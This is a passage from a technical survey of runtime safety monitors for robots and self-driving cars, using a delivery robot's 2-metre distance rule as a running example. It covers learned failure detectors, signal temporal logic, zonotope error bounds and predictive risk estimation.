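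Real failures are scarce, so researchers often use fault injection: they blur images, add fog or deliberately mistrain the network. Because they know what went wrong and when, they can measure how many faults a monitor catches and how quickly, and they can give several monitors the same test. But the results depend on which faults they choose. A monitor that detects 90% of digitally blurred images may miss a thumbprint on the lens that blurs only one corner. These tests also don't measure how often real faults occur, so researchers can't use them to predict how many dangerous errors a monitor will miss in a year.

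### MarMot on a small rover and in a simulator

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a small four-wheeled rover whose network follows a track marked with coloured tape. They altered its camera images with 13 digital filters, changed the surroundings with obstacles, darkness or covered lines, and replaced the network with badly trained ones. They also recorded milder versions of these problems, in which the rover stayed on the track. They set each monitor's threshold 10% above its highest score in seven normal laps.

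The table combines results from two circuits. Except in the last column, it gives the share of runs ending off the track in which the monitor raised an alarm.

| Monitor | Image filters | Changed surroundings | Badly trained networks | False alarms with milder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 50% | 50% | 100% | 34% |
| MarMot, darker image | 24% | 33% | 83% | 19% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 34% | 11% | 43% | 13% |
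| Best of four autoencoders | 22% | 14% | about 10% | 9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

The mirror check caught the most failures but also raised an alarm in a third of the runs the rover completed safely. It separated dangerous from harmless training faults perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. For image filters, its AUROC was 0.86 on one circuit and 0.40, worse than chance, on the other. The figures in the column for changed surroundings are rough because they are based on only 18 failures.

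In a driving simulator, a variational autoencoder, a type that also learns how its compressed images are distributed, caught all 65 departures from the road in rain, fog, snow or changing daylight. MarMot's mirror check caught 54% of them. On the rover, the same type of autoencoder had caught only about a tenth of the failures from filters and changed surroundings. One likely reason is that the simulator's normal drive came from the autoencoder's own training data, which made bad weather stand out, while the rover drove on circuits the autoencoder had not seen. For badly trained networks in the simulator, MarMot's contrast check was best, catching 88% of 180 departures compared with the variational autoencoder's 79%.

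Timing also limited the benefit. With filters or changed surroundings, the rover went off the track after an average of only 5 to 7 seconds, and allowing for a delay of one or two seconds made every monitor much worse. With bad training, the rover took 20 to 40 seconds to go off the track, and a four-second delay hardly affected MarMot. Most of MarMot's checks ran on the rover's own computer within the 0.1 seconds between images, but Monte Carlo dropout took 0.175 seconds.

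### Robots that learn whole tasks

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs movements. These robots have no separate pedestrian detector or planner to monitor. *SAFE* (2025) notes that such models succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones. Monitors for these models usually predict whether the whole attempt at a task will fail.

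The SAFE detector is a small network that reads the large model's internal features at each step and outputs a failure score. It learns from attempts labelled only as successes or failures. *SAFE* reports AUROC averaged over four simulated set-ups. On tasks from the training set, the detector scored 0.81, the Mahalanobis distance 0.80 and the best comparison with stored examples 0.81. On new tasks, these scores fell to 0.78, 0.67 and 0.74. The larger drops for the last two methods fit the argument of Guérin and colleagues, since a new task looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot succeeds at it. The model's own action probabilities, available in two set-ups, scored only 0.54 to 0.62 on new tasks.

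Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, found a weakness in SAFE's training. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the correct grasp as part of the failure. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, is instead trained to make the highest score in a failed attempt exceed the highest score in a successful one, and to make scores within a failed attempt higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

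The reported metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. On new tasks with a real robot arm, Hide-and-Seek scored 91% for moving cubes and 97% for kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for the better version of SAFE. On familiar cube tasks, SAFE scored slightly higher, at 99% compared with 97%.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. FIPER measures how unfamiliar a scene is using a small network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful attempts. The copies get worse on unfamiliar images. FIPER also has the robot's policy (the network that chooses its movements) propose many next movements, and measures the policy's uncertainty by how scattered they are. It raises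 an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy is uncertain over several steps.

Across three simulated and two real tasks, this method caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. Raising an alarm on either sign alone caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of successes. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 68% for a method that checks whether successive planned movements agree. That method is one of two parts of Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). The other part uses a vision-language model to track the robot's progress.

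FIPER's false alarms show how much the conformal guarantee depends on its assumptions. Römer and colleagues set thresholds to target false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. The version that flagged 35% of successful runs used a threshold without a formal guarantee. A threshold with a guarantee still flagged 16%, probably because many test runs had changed objects or starting positions and so did not resemble the calibration runs. The real tasks also had only ten calibration runs each, so a conformal p-value could not fall below 1/11, or about 9%.

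In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address this mismatch by adding attempts made under altered conditions to SAFE's training and calibration data. They place distracting objects in the scene, reword the instruction and let the robot try again. They then test the detectors under stronger changes, such as new objects, clutter and different lighting.

One of their two measures, the F1 score, combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. With one policy on a real robot, SAFECAST raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed. With another policy, SAFECAST scored 0.81, ahead of constant alarms at 0.77 and SAFE at 0.75. Constant alarms would be useless in practice, but they score well because F1 doesn't count the successes during which a monitor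 correctly stays silent. On the other measure, an AUROC calculated so that constant alarms score 0, SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies, from 0.26 to 0.38 and from 0.55 to 0.67. The results suggest that a detector that scores well on familiar scenes can be much less useful when the room changes.

### Checking whether the scene makes sense

A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, can use general knowledge that a pedestrian detector lacks. For example, it may recognise that traffic lights on the back of a truck are cargo. Brusnicki and colleagues have such a model describe the road, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before it judges whether the scene is anomalous. The share of anomalies it caught was about 18.5 percentage points higher than with simpler prompts.

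They then used the results to train a smaller model that answers in one step. It caught 90.8% of anomalies in real driving images, with an overall accuracy of 93.8%. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, this implies false alarms on about 3% of the normal ones, or more than 100 an hour at one image a second. Another language model produced the labels, which two people then reviewed and corrected, so any error they missed counts as correct.

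*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks how a car reacts to an odd scene, because the scene is not necessarily a problem if the car reacts correctly. Its model takes a short clip that ends before the outcome, predicts whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, and compares this with what the car did. Braking hard for a stop sign on a billboard is an error, and so is driving over a fire hose that firefighters are using.

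On 235 computer-generated clips, the method caught 77% of wrong reactions, compared with 54% for the same model judging the whole video at once, but false alarms rose from 7% to 12%. A closely related version, with the cut-off chosen by hand for each clip, caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous.

Speed is the other obstacle. The hand-timed version took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, long enough for the delivery robot to travel about 70 metres. Even the much faster vision-language monitor that Park and colleagues tested took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 71%, while Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second and reached 84%. Their rule put the vision-language monitor at a disadvantage, because it counted a whole attempt as a failure if the monitor judged any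 single frame to be one. For now, the slower scene checks are better suited to finding mistakes in recorded trips than to stopping a robot in front of a person.

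## Checking formal safety requirements with uncertain measurements

After the delivery robot detects a person and estimates the distance, a monitor checks whether the robot is following its written rule, "Always stay at least 2 metres from people." To automate this check, engineers must define how long "always" lasts and what the monitor reports when the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the robot is complying. They define the duration in a formal language and handle the uncertainty by carrying the possible error through the whole calculation. The 2-metre limit comes from an earlier hazard analysis, and the monitor does not reassess it.

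### The 2-metre rule in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about measured quantities over time. For a ten-minute trip, the rule becomes

□[0,600] (d ≥ 2)

Here d is the distance to the nearest person in metres. The square means "always", and the numbers in brackets are time bounds in seconds, counted from the start of the trip. A diamond means "eventually", which is to say at least once within the bounds. One operator can contain another:

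□[0,600] (d < 3 → ◇[0,1] (v ≤ 0.5))

Under this rule, whenever a person is within 3 metres, the robot's speed v must drop to 0.5 metres per second or less within one second. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of the same form to monitor a simulated incubator for tempeh, a fermented soybean food. Whenever the temperature falls below a minimum, it must recover within a set time. After the simulated lid opened, the temperature stayed below the minimum for too long, and the monitor reported a violation.

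Such a rule also has a robustness score, or margin. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, build it up from the parts of the rule:

- A comparison scores its own margin, so d ≥ 2 scores d − 2.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score within its time bounds, and "eventually" takes the largest.

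For the 2-metre rule, robustness is therefore the smallest margin over time. Distances of 3.1, 2.4 and 4.0 metres give margins of 1.1, 0.4 and 2.0 metres, so the trip's robustness is 0.4.

Scoring the slowing rule takes one more step, because "if A, then B" is treated as "not A, or B", and an "or" takes the larger of its two scores. Suppose a person is 2.8 metres away and the robot's speed falls to 0.4 metres per second within the next second. "Not within 3 metres" scores −0.2 and "eventually slow" scores 0.1, so the rule scores 0.1 and the robot passes. But the first score is in metres and the second is in metres per second, so engineers have to scale them before the combined number means much.

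The signal can also change between samples, although Deshmukh and colleagues assume that it keeps its value until the next sample arrives. If the robot measures its distance to a person ten times a second, and that distance can change by up to 3 metres per second, it could shrink by 15 centimetres and recover between two equal readings. A monitor that must never miss a violation has to subtract those 15 centimetres from the measured distance as well. The examples below omit this correction.

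### Two reasons for an "unknown" verdict

Halfway through a trip, the monitor has no measurements from the second half, so Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval that contains every score the finished trip could still get. If the closest approach so far is 2.6 metres, the final score can't exceed 0.6, but it could still fall to −2 if the robot touches someone. The verdict is "satisfied" if the whole interval lies above zero, "violated" if it lies below, and "unknown" otherwise.

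Updating such intervals takes more computation than giving a plain true-or-false verdict. In a laptop benchmark by Thomsen and colleagues, checking a rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must soon follow" with intervals took 469 microseconds per reading. A monitor that only reported true or false, as early as it could, took 0.27 microseconds. Both are fast enough for a robot that takes a reading every 100 milliseconds.

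Measurement error can also make a verdict "unknown". Suppose the robot must stay at least 2 metres away and reads a distance of 2.3 metres, with an error of up to 0.5 metres either way. The true distance is then between 1.8 and 2.8 metres, so the margin is between −0.2 and 0.8 metres. That interval includes zero, so the verdict is "unknown" and a sound monitor warns.

*pacSTL* (2025) describes interval signal temporal logic, which carries such ranges through the whole rule. For "always", the result runs from the smallest lower end to the smallest upper end. If the robot reads 2.9, 2.3 and 2.6 metres during a trip, the margin for the trip is again between −0.2 and 0.8.

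The end of the trip resolves the uncertainty about the future, but not about the 2.3-metre reading. The only general remedy is a better measurement. With an error of up to 0.5 metres, every reading between 1.5 and 2.5 metres gives "unknown", so a sound monitor would warn almost constantly on a busy pavement. Halving the error would narrow that range to 1.75 to 2.25 metres. Given the probability of each error, a monitor could also separate likely violations from unlikely ones, but it would then be estimating risk instead of proving a verdict.

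### Monitors that compute with streams

Many rules need some arithmetic before the monitor can check them. Stream-based monitors treat each sensor as an input stream of values and calculate output streams from it, much as a spreadsheet fills a column with a formula. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, explain one such language, RTLola, using a drone that has to avoid other aircraft. An adaptation for the delivery robot could look like this:

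```
input distance: Float
output closer := distance.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: distance) > distance
trigger distance < 2.0 "Too close to a person"
trigger closer && distance < 3.0 "Person getting closer"
```

The second line checks whether the previous distance was larger than the current one. The first reading has no previous value, so the line uses the current one instead. The triggers are conditions that raise an alarm.

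Before the robot starts, RTLola can calculate how many old values the monitor must store, which in this example is a single distance. It also rejects circular rules, which cannot be computed. These checks matter on small onboard computers, where a monitor that ran out of memory would fail during the trip. According to Baumeister and colleagues, engineers have applied RTLola to uncrewed research aircraft at the German Aerospace Center and to an electric aircraft made by Volocopter.

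RTLola treats every input as exact. Its extension RLola, which Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, describe, adds slack variables, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. They represent the two kinds of error in the measurement standard ISO 5725, constant bias and random noise. For a lidar with a bias of up to 0.3 metres and noise of up to 0.1 metres, the model is

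reading(t) = true distance(t) + 0.3 b + 0.1 e(t)

The slack variable b has one fixed value for the whole trip, while e(t) takes a new value at every reading.

RLola replaces the verdict "unknown" with an overlap percentage. An engineer sets a threshold for how much of the possible range must lie beyond a limit before the monitor raises an alarm. For the reading of 2.3 metres, 20% of the range from 1.8 to 2.8 lies below the limit of 2 metres. A threshold of 65%, which Finkbeiner and colleagues use in one example, would not trigger an alarm, but a threshold of 1% would. The percentage isn't a probability, because the error model doesn't specify which errors within the range are more likely. The monitor is strictly sound only with a threshold of zero, since any higher threshold accepts some readings for which the true distance could violate the limit.

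### Why simple intervals exaggerate the error

Suppose the robot calculates how fast a person is approaching from two distance readings, 3.0 metres and, half a second later, 2.5 metres. With a bias of up to 0.3 metres and noise of up to 0.1, each reading can be wrong by up to 0.4 metres. Interval arithmetic treats the two errors as unrelated and adds them, so the difference is 0.5 metres with an error of up to 0.8. The approach speed could be anything from −0.6 to 2.6 metres per second, so the monitor can't determine whether the person is coming closer.

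But both readings contain the same bias, and subtraction removes it:

(3.0 − 0.3 b − 0.1 e₁) − (2.5 − 0.3 b − 0.1 e₂) = 0.5 − 0.1 e₁ + 0.1 e₂

Only the two noise terms remain, so the error is at most 0.2 metres. The person is approaching at 0.6 to 1.4 metres per second.

A zonotope is the set of all combinations of values that such expressions allow. It has a centre c and a list of generators g, one for each slack variable:

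c + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₖgₖ, with every s between −1 and 1

The zonotope for the two distances has its centre at (3.0, 2.5). The shared bias gives the generator (0.3, 0.3), and the noise gives (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The zonotope is a narrow hexagon along the diagonal, because a bias moves both distances together. Interval arithmetic would give an enclosing square with more than twice the area. The extra area contains only combinations that the error model rules out, such as one distance 0.4 metres too long and the other 0.4 metres too short.

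Zonotopes don't improve the verdict on the 2-metre rule for a single reading, because the monitor compares one distance with a fixed limit. No errors cancel, so the error stays at 0.4 metres. Zonotopes help when a calculation subtracts readings that share an error, as it does for speeds. They also help when a robot tracks its position and drives back the way it came, because a constant error in its distance sensor then largely cancels.

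### Using later readings to settle earlier ones

A shared bias also makes verdicts from different moments depend on each other. Suppose the delivery robot has to stay between 2 and 5 metres from a customer it is following, and its lidar reads 1.8 metres at one moment and 5.2 metres at another. The error can be up to 0.4 metres, so each reading on its own is consistent with the robot being within the limits. If the robot was within them at the first moment, the lidar read at least 0.2 metres short. Noise explains at most 0.1 metres of that, so the bias must have made readings at least 0.1 metres too short. If the robot was within the limits at the second moment, the same bias must have made readings at least 0.1 metres too long. The bias can't have done both, so the robot broke the rule at least once, although the readings don't show when.

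Finkbeiner and colleagues automate this reasoning for recorded trips. They translate the readings, the error model and the rule into equations, and a solver searches for a set of errors under which the robot never broke the rule. If none exists, the violation is certain. In their example, the solver proved that a warehouse robot had broken the rule, although its live monitor had reported no violation because less than 65% of the possible range lay beyond the limit at each moment.

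The method is too slow for live use. On a recorded car journey of about 5,500 events, the solver hadn't finished after an hour. A live monitor also doesn't have enough memory to keep every old equation, so it loses some of this hindsight.

### Why zonotopes grow and how to shrink them

Each reading adds a noise term. If the robot tracks its position by adding up wheel readings, the first reading's noise is still part of the position estimate an hour later. At ten readings a second, the estimate would by then depend on 36,000 slack variables, and each further step would take longer to compute.

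Sometimes the monitor can merge terms without losing precision. On a straight corridor, 0.1 e₁ + 0.1 e₂ can take the same values as 0.2 e, so one term can replace both. Finkbeiner and colleagues identify a class of rules for which such merging always keeps the number of terms limited. The class includes rules for a robot that can move in only eight directions, but not for one that turns freely, because each error then affects the eastward and northward position in a different proportion.

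The monitor then has to replace the zonotope with a simpler one that encloses it. Suppose two errors shift the robot's position by up to (0.10, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.10) metres east and north. The simplest enclosure is a box that extends 0.15 metres in each direction. The box is exact for a rule about the eastward position alone. But for a kerb that runs diagonally, the monitor might need the eastward position minus the northward one. The zonotope bounds the error in that difference at 0.10 metres, while the box bounds it at 0.30. The loss of precision may therefore appear only later, when the calculation combines the two coordinates.

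An enclosure contains every possible position, so it can add false alarms but not missed ones. In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of computing the enclosure for a simulated factory robot that must stay inside a boundary. The simple box had a false alarm rate of 6.6%, and the best method had a rate of 2.5%. In a related test, all the methods took less than 100 microseconds per reading.

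### Switching methods on a robot arm

*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* tests whether a monitor performs better if it changes its reduction method during a run. The test uses a simulated robot arm with five joints that must not enter a forbidden region. The arm supplies ten readings a second. The simulated measurement errors, modelled on ISO 5725, are rounding, jitter, distortion from a displaced magnet in the joint sensor, and errors in calibration and in finding the joint's zero position.

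The monitor can use any of four known methods. Girard's and Combastel's methods both keep the most important generators and put a box around the rest, but they rank the generators differently. The PCA method uses a box rotated to align with the directions in which the errors vary most. Scott's method folds smaller generators into the ones it keeps. The table gives false-alarm rates over 20 simulated runs for the middle of seven size limits.

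| How the monitor chooses a method | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Always PCA | 62.1% |
| Always Scott | 39.7% |
| Always Girard | 32.6% |
| Always Combastel | 29.7% |
| Best method for the current reading | 2.0% |
| Search that also predicts the next four readings | 1.8% |
| One small neural network | 5.1% |
| Three networks that vote | 1.9% |
| Three networks, with a search when they disagree | 1.8% |

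Almost all of the improvement comes from switching between methods, and looking ahead adds little. The best selectors chose Scott's method about 85% of the time, although it did badly alone. It requires a matrix that the computer can invert, and over a long run the zonotope often stops yielding one. Scott's method probably works better in combination because an occasional step with another method restores a suitable shape.

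The selectors ran on one core of a Raspberry Pi 5. The searches took nearly all of the 100 milliseconds between readings. The neural networks, trained to imitate a search, added very little to the time of the reduction. Each network has only two layers of 32 neurons, and the three networks agreed on 94% of 69,120 choices.

The rates count only the alarms that the reduction adds, because the comparison is with an unreduced zonotope rather than with the arm's true position. An alarm that the sensor errors alone would cause doesn't count as false, so an operator would see more needless alarms than the table shows. Even a rate of 1.8% means about 640 extra alarms an hour at ten checks a second, although many would probably come in bursts. The best fixed method would give about 10,700 an hour.

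### If the assumed error bounds are wrong

The arm's monitor missed no violation in about 700,000 checks. This was expected, because every method replaces a zonotope with a set that encloses it. The result confirms that the software works as designed, but it can't show whether the error bounds would hold for a real arm, because the simulation drew its errors from the same model that the monitor assumed.

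Suppose the monitor assumes an error of up to 0.5 metres, but someone has knocked the delivery robot's lidar and its readings are now 0.8 metres too long. A person stands 1.9 metres away, and the lidar reads 2.7. The monitor calculates a range from 2.2 to 3.2 metres and reports "satisfied", when "unknown" would have led to a warning. A better reduction method doesn't help, and may even make the problem worse, because a tighter zonotope leaves less accidental slack to absorb an unexpected error.

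Unlike interval bounds, zonotope bounds also require the bias to stay constant. If a bump changes the lidar's bias from −0.3 to 0.3 metres between two readings, their difference can be wrong by 0.8 metres, which exceeds the zonotope bound of 0.2 metres. The interval bound of 0.8 metres still holds because each reading is still within 0.4 metres of the truth.

Engineers also cannot rely on very wide bounds. Real sensors occasionally make huge errors, as the campus robot's GPS receiver did, and a bound wide enough to cover them all would make nearly every verdict "unknown". A bound that covers 99.9% of readings would still miss 36 readings an hour.

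The monitor can test part of the error model while the robot is operating. If the robot is parked in front of a wall, two lidar readings of the distance to the wall should differ by at most 0.2 metres. A larger difference proves that the noise exceeds its bound or that the bias has changed. A constant bias of 0.8 metres would not affect the difference, so detecting it requires an independent measurement.

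### Rules over learned image representations

All of this assumes that the rule concerns a quantity with a known error bound. Many useful conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the parcel", have no dedicated sensor. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines such conditions using reference images supplied by an engineer. A trained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The condition counts as true when the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to that of a reference image.

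The operators "always" and "eventually" then work as before. In one example, the reference images show an object that the gripper isn't holding, and the rule requires that the gripper never hold it. Four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 away from the references, and the threshold is 0.409. The margins (threshold minus distance) are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth image, in which the gripper has grasped the object.

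The threshold comes from labelled runs. One option is to pick the value that best balances false and missed detections. The other is conformal prediction, which ranks a new case among recorded ones. For each recorded run, this method takes the largest distance among the images in which the condition was true. With 40 runs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. In a new run under the same conditions, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of detecting the condition in all the images where it is true.

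That guarantee improves safety for a condition such as "close to an obstacle", where the danger is a missed detection. But it reduces safety for "has reached the safe parking place", because a more generous threshold makes the monitor more likely to report that the robot has arrived when it hasn't.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car whose true position they knew. The conformal threshold raised the share of goal images that the monitor recognised from 83% to 93%, while the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. In every test run, the monitor correctly determined whether the car had reached two goals in the right order. But it missed 6% to 8% of the images in which the car was near an obstacle, depending on the threshold, and about 30% of its "near" reports were wrong.

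On three simulated tasks with robot arms, the method's F1 score averaged 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the better of two other embedding-based monitors. All three monitors scored below 0.6 on a block-sorting task. On recordings of five real tasks, the method averaged 0.81 and got the order of steps right in four. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, averaged 0.39, but it is a weak baseline, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. The labels for these recordings also came from the gripper's position signal, which an ordinary monitor could have read directly.

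*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* keeps the physical quantities in the rule. A network estimates the safety margins from images, and conformal prediction turns each estimate into a lower bound. At a randomly chosen moment of a trip, the true margin is at least this large with 90% probability. One version of the monitor estimates the current margins and combines them over time, and the other directly estimates the smallest margin over a recent period. At a simulated crossroads, the first version needed an error allowance four times as large as the second's when the rule covered the last 16 steps, but a smaller allowance when the rule covered only the last step.

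The tests on real traffic show that a monitor can meet a 90% guarantee and still miss many rare dangers. They used small overhead images drawn from Waymo's records of road users' movements, which are easier to interpret than camera images. One safety rule held at 96% of moments. The second version of the monitor certified 85% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct, but it also certified about 32% of the unsafe moments. Because only 4% of moments were unsafe, a monitor could be wrong about all of them and still meet the 90% target. A stricter setting, whose guarantee covers whole trips, gave no false certificates in the test but certified only 52% of moments.

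Learned conditions therefore give engineers a success rate in familiar situations instead of a proof that holds under stated error bounds. Thresholds on distances between embeddings also have no physical units. Engineers can compare 2 metres with a braking distance, but an embedding distance of 0.409 might correspond to one metre in one street and three in another. If the developers replace the network, all the distances change and they have to set every threshold again. For the delivery robot, it would make more sense to measure the 2 metres with the lidar and use learned conditions only for what the lidar can't sense, such as whether a customer has taken the parcel.

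## Estimating the risk of a violation before it happens

A monitor that raises an alarm when the distance falls below 2 metres reports a violation that the robot can no longer prevent. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot travels 0.75 metres in the half-second before it starts braking. If it then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, it travels another 0.75 metres, so it needs 1.5 seconds and 1.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the violation.

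A larger alarm distance would gain the time at a high price. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres while the robot stops, so the limit would have to be 2 + 1.5 + 2.25 = 5.75 metres. The robot would then also stop for people who are walking away, and on a busy pavement it would hardly move. A predictive monitor instead estimates the risk over the next h steps, given the observations z in the trace so far:

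risk = P(violation within the next h steps | z₀, z₁, …, zₜ)

At ten steps a second, the horizon h must be at least 15 steps to leave the robot time to stop. A longer horizon leaves more time but makes predictions less accurate. Sankaranarayanan, in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, describes two ways to predict a drone's path. One infers how the drone is steering and extrapolates, for example 4 or 6 seconds ahead. The other infers the drone's goal, such as reaching a place while avoiding a mountain. Inferring the goal is more accurate over longer horizons, but it relies on a simplified model of motion and a restricted list of possible goals.

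### Filtering with a hidden Markov model

The monitor first has to estimate the present state, because it has only sensor readings. Suppose there is a probability of 0.1 that a person is near the robot, say within 5 metres. The camera detects a person who is near with a probability of 0.9, and reports one who isn't there with a probability of 0.2. After one detection, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) = 0.33 that someone is near. After two independent detections of the same scene, it gives

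(0.1 × 0.9²) / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.2²) = 0.081 / 0.117 = 0.69

If one reflection in a shop window would cause a false detection in both images, the second image adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.33.

People also move between images. A hidden Markov model covers this with transition probabilities, and the monitor alternates between two calculations, which together are called filtering:

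1. Predict. Suppose a person who is near stays near until the next step with a probability of 0.8, and someone new comes near with a probability of 0.05. The probability that someone is near falls from 0.69 to 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.05 = 0.57.
2. Update. Another detection raises it to 0.86, and an image without a detection lowers it to 0.14.

The monitor calculates the risk by multiplying the danger of each state by that state's probability and adding the results. Suppose the probability that the robot breaks the 2-metre rule within the next 15 steps is 0.3 if someone is near and 0.01 otherwise. After the two detections, the probability that someone is near is 0.69, so the risk is 0.69 × 0.3 + 0.31 × 0.01 = 0.21.

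Filtering also handles missing data. If the camera drops an image, the monitor predicts without updating. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) credits Stoller and colleagues with an early use of this idea. They reduced the overhead of monitoring a program by observing only samples of its events, then used a hidden Markov model to fill the gaps and calculate the probability that the program had satisfied a rule.

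Some behaviour, such as the route another company's robot will choose, has no known probabilities. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extends risk monitoring to models that include both such choices and events with known probabilities. Filtering is harder in these models because each sequence of choices can lead to a different estimate. With two options per step, there are 1,024 sequences after ten steps.

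### Cautious monitors for uncertain probabilities

The camera's false-detection rate of 0.2 is an estimate. If developers know only that the rate lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the probability that someone is near after two detections could be from 0.5 to 0.9. A cautious monitor uses 0.9. With the same figures for the danger of each state, this raises the estimated risk from 0.21 to 0.27, so with an alarm threshold of 0.25, only the cautious monitor would stop the robot.

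The false-detection rate that gives the highest risk depends on what the sensor reports, so developers can't pick one pessimistic rate in advance, and the monitor has to search for the worst case separately for each trace. After a detection, the lowest rate gives the highest risk because it makes the detection more credible, while after an empty image, the highest rate does.

Skurka and colleagues estimate this risk with their interval models, and show that the computing time grows only polynomially with the trace's length. They call a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never below that of the ideal monitor, the most accurate one possible. An interval monitor takes the maximum risk over all models within its intervals, so it is cautious whenever the true probabilities lie within them.

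The intervals come from recorded or simulated runs. Each starts almost as wide as possible, for example from 0.01 to 0.99, and counts as if it rested on a few earlier observations, say ten. If a pedestrian turned towards the robot in 9 of 90 recorded cases, the new limits are

(10 × 0.01 + 9) / 100 = 0.09 and (10 × 0.99 + 9) / 100 = 0.19

When new data contradict the old interval, the method gives the old interval less weight, say five observations instead of ten. Suppose the runs contain only two cases from one street corner, and the pedestrian turned in neither. An ordinary hidden Markov model that relies on frequencies would set the probability of turning to 0. The method's interval would still range from 0.01 to 0.71, so the monitor would still account for a possible turn.

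Rarely visited states keep wide intervals for a long time, so Skurka and colleagues use conformance testing to direct the learning towards them. They sample traces and calculate the lowest and highest risk that the current model allows for each. If the average gap between the two is too wide, they collect more runs that start near the problematic traces, update the intervals and test again. On one benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. On a small runway benchmark, it made little difference.

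### Results against monitors without a model

The benchmarks simulate a plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it, two robots that must not collide, and the board game snakes and ladders. Skurka and colleagues compared their interval monitor with two that learn from observations without a model of the system, one using regression and the other a neural network with conformal prediction. In the smaller benchmarks, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous traces than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal one. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers withheld some state variables. Regression missed far more dangerous traces in that version.

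The conformal monitor was much less accurate, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because, as Skurka and colleagues note, its designers intended it for systems with deterministic motion. Comparing the interval monitor with an ordinary hidden Markov model is fairer. In one of the two-robot benchmarks, the hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, usually by a small amount, while the interval monitor almost never did.

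Caution costs computing time. These figures are for a two-robot benchmark with 2,161 states:

| Monitor | Training time | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval model with conformance testing | 110 seconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 9 seconds | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Regression | 10 seconds | 0.003 milliseconds |
| Conformal prediction | 345 seconds, on a graphics processor | 1.6 milliseconds |

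An estimate every 20 milliseconds is fast enough for the delivery robot, although the researchers measured these times on a server. The number of states is a bigger obstacle. No method learned a reasonable monitor for the two largest runway benchmarks, one with 10,760 states and the other a simplified version of a model with 21,520. A pavement can easily have more. On a map with 3,000 squares, two pedestrians can be in 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million, combinations of positions. Skurka and colleagues suspect the methods failed partly because violations were much rarer in the large benchmarks. Violations should be rare on a real pavement too.

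The guarantee of caution holds only if the model has the same states as the real system and every true probability lies within its interval. Learning ensures this only as the amount of data grows without limit. If pedestrians at the street corner turn 80% of the time, the interval from 0.01 to 0.71 misses the true probability because of just two unlucky observations. Leaving out a relevant state variable, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone, also removes the guarantee that the intervals converge.

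### Conformal regions for future states

Conformal prediction avoids modelling how people move. It takes any predictor, including a neural network, and measures how wrong its predictions were in recorded cases, much as a conformal p-value ranks a new score among recorded ones. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to rules in signal temporal logic. On the delivery robot, their direct method would work like this:

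1. Developers record K encounters with people that they did not use to train the predictor.
2. For each one, they subtract the actual safety margin from the predicted margin. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They sort the errors and take the p-th smallest as the bound C, where p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, and δ is the accepted probability of failure.
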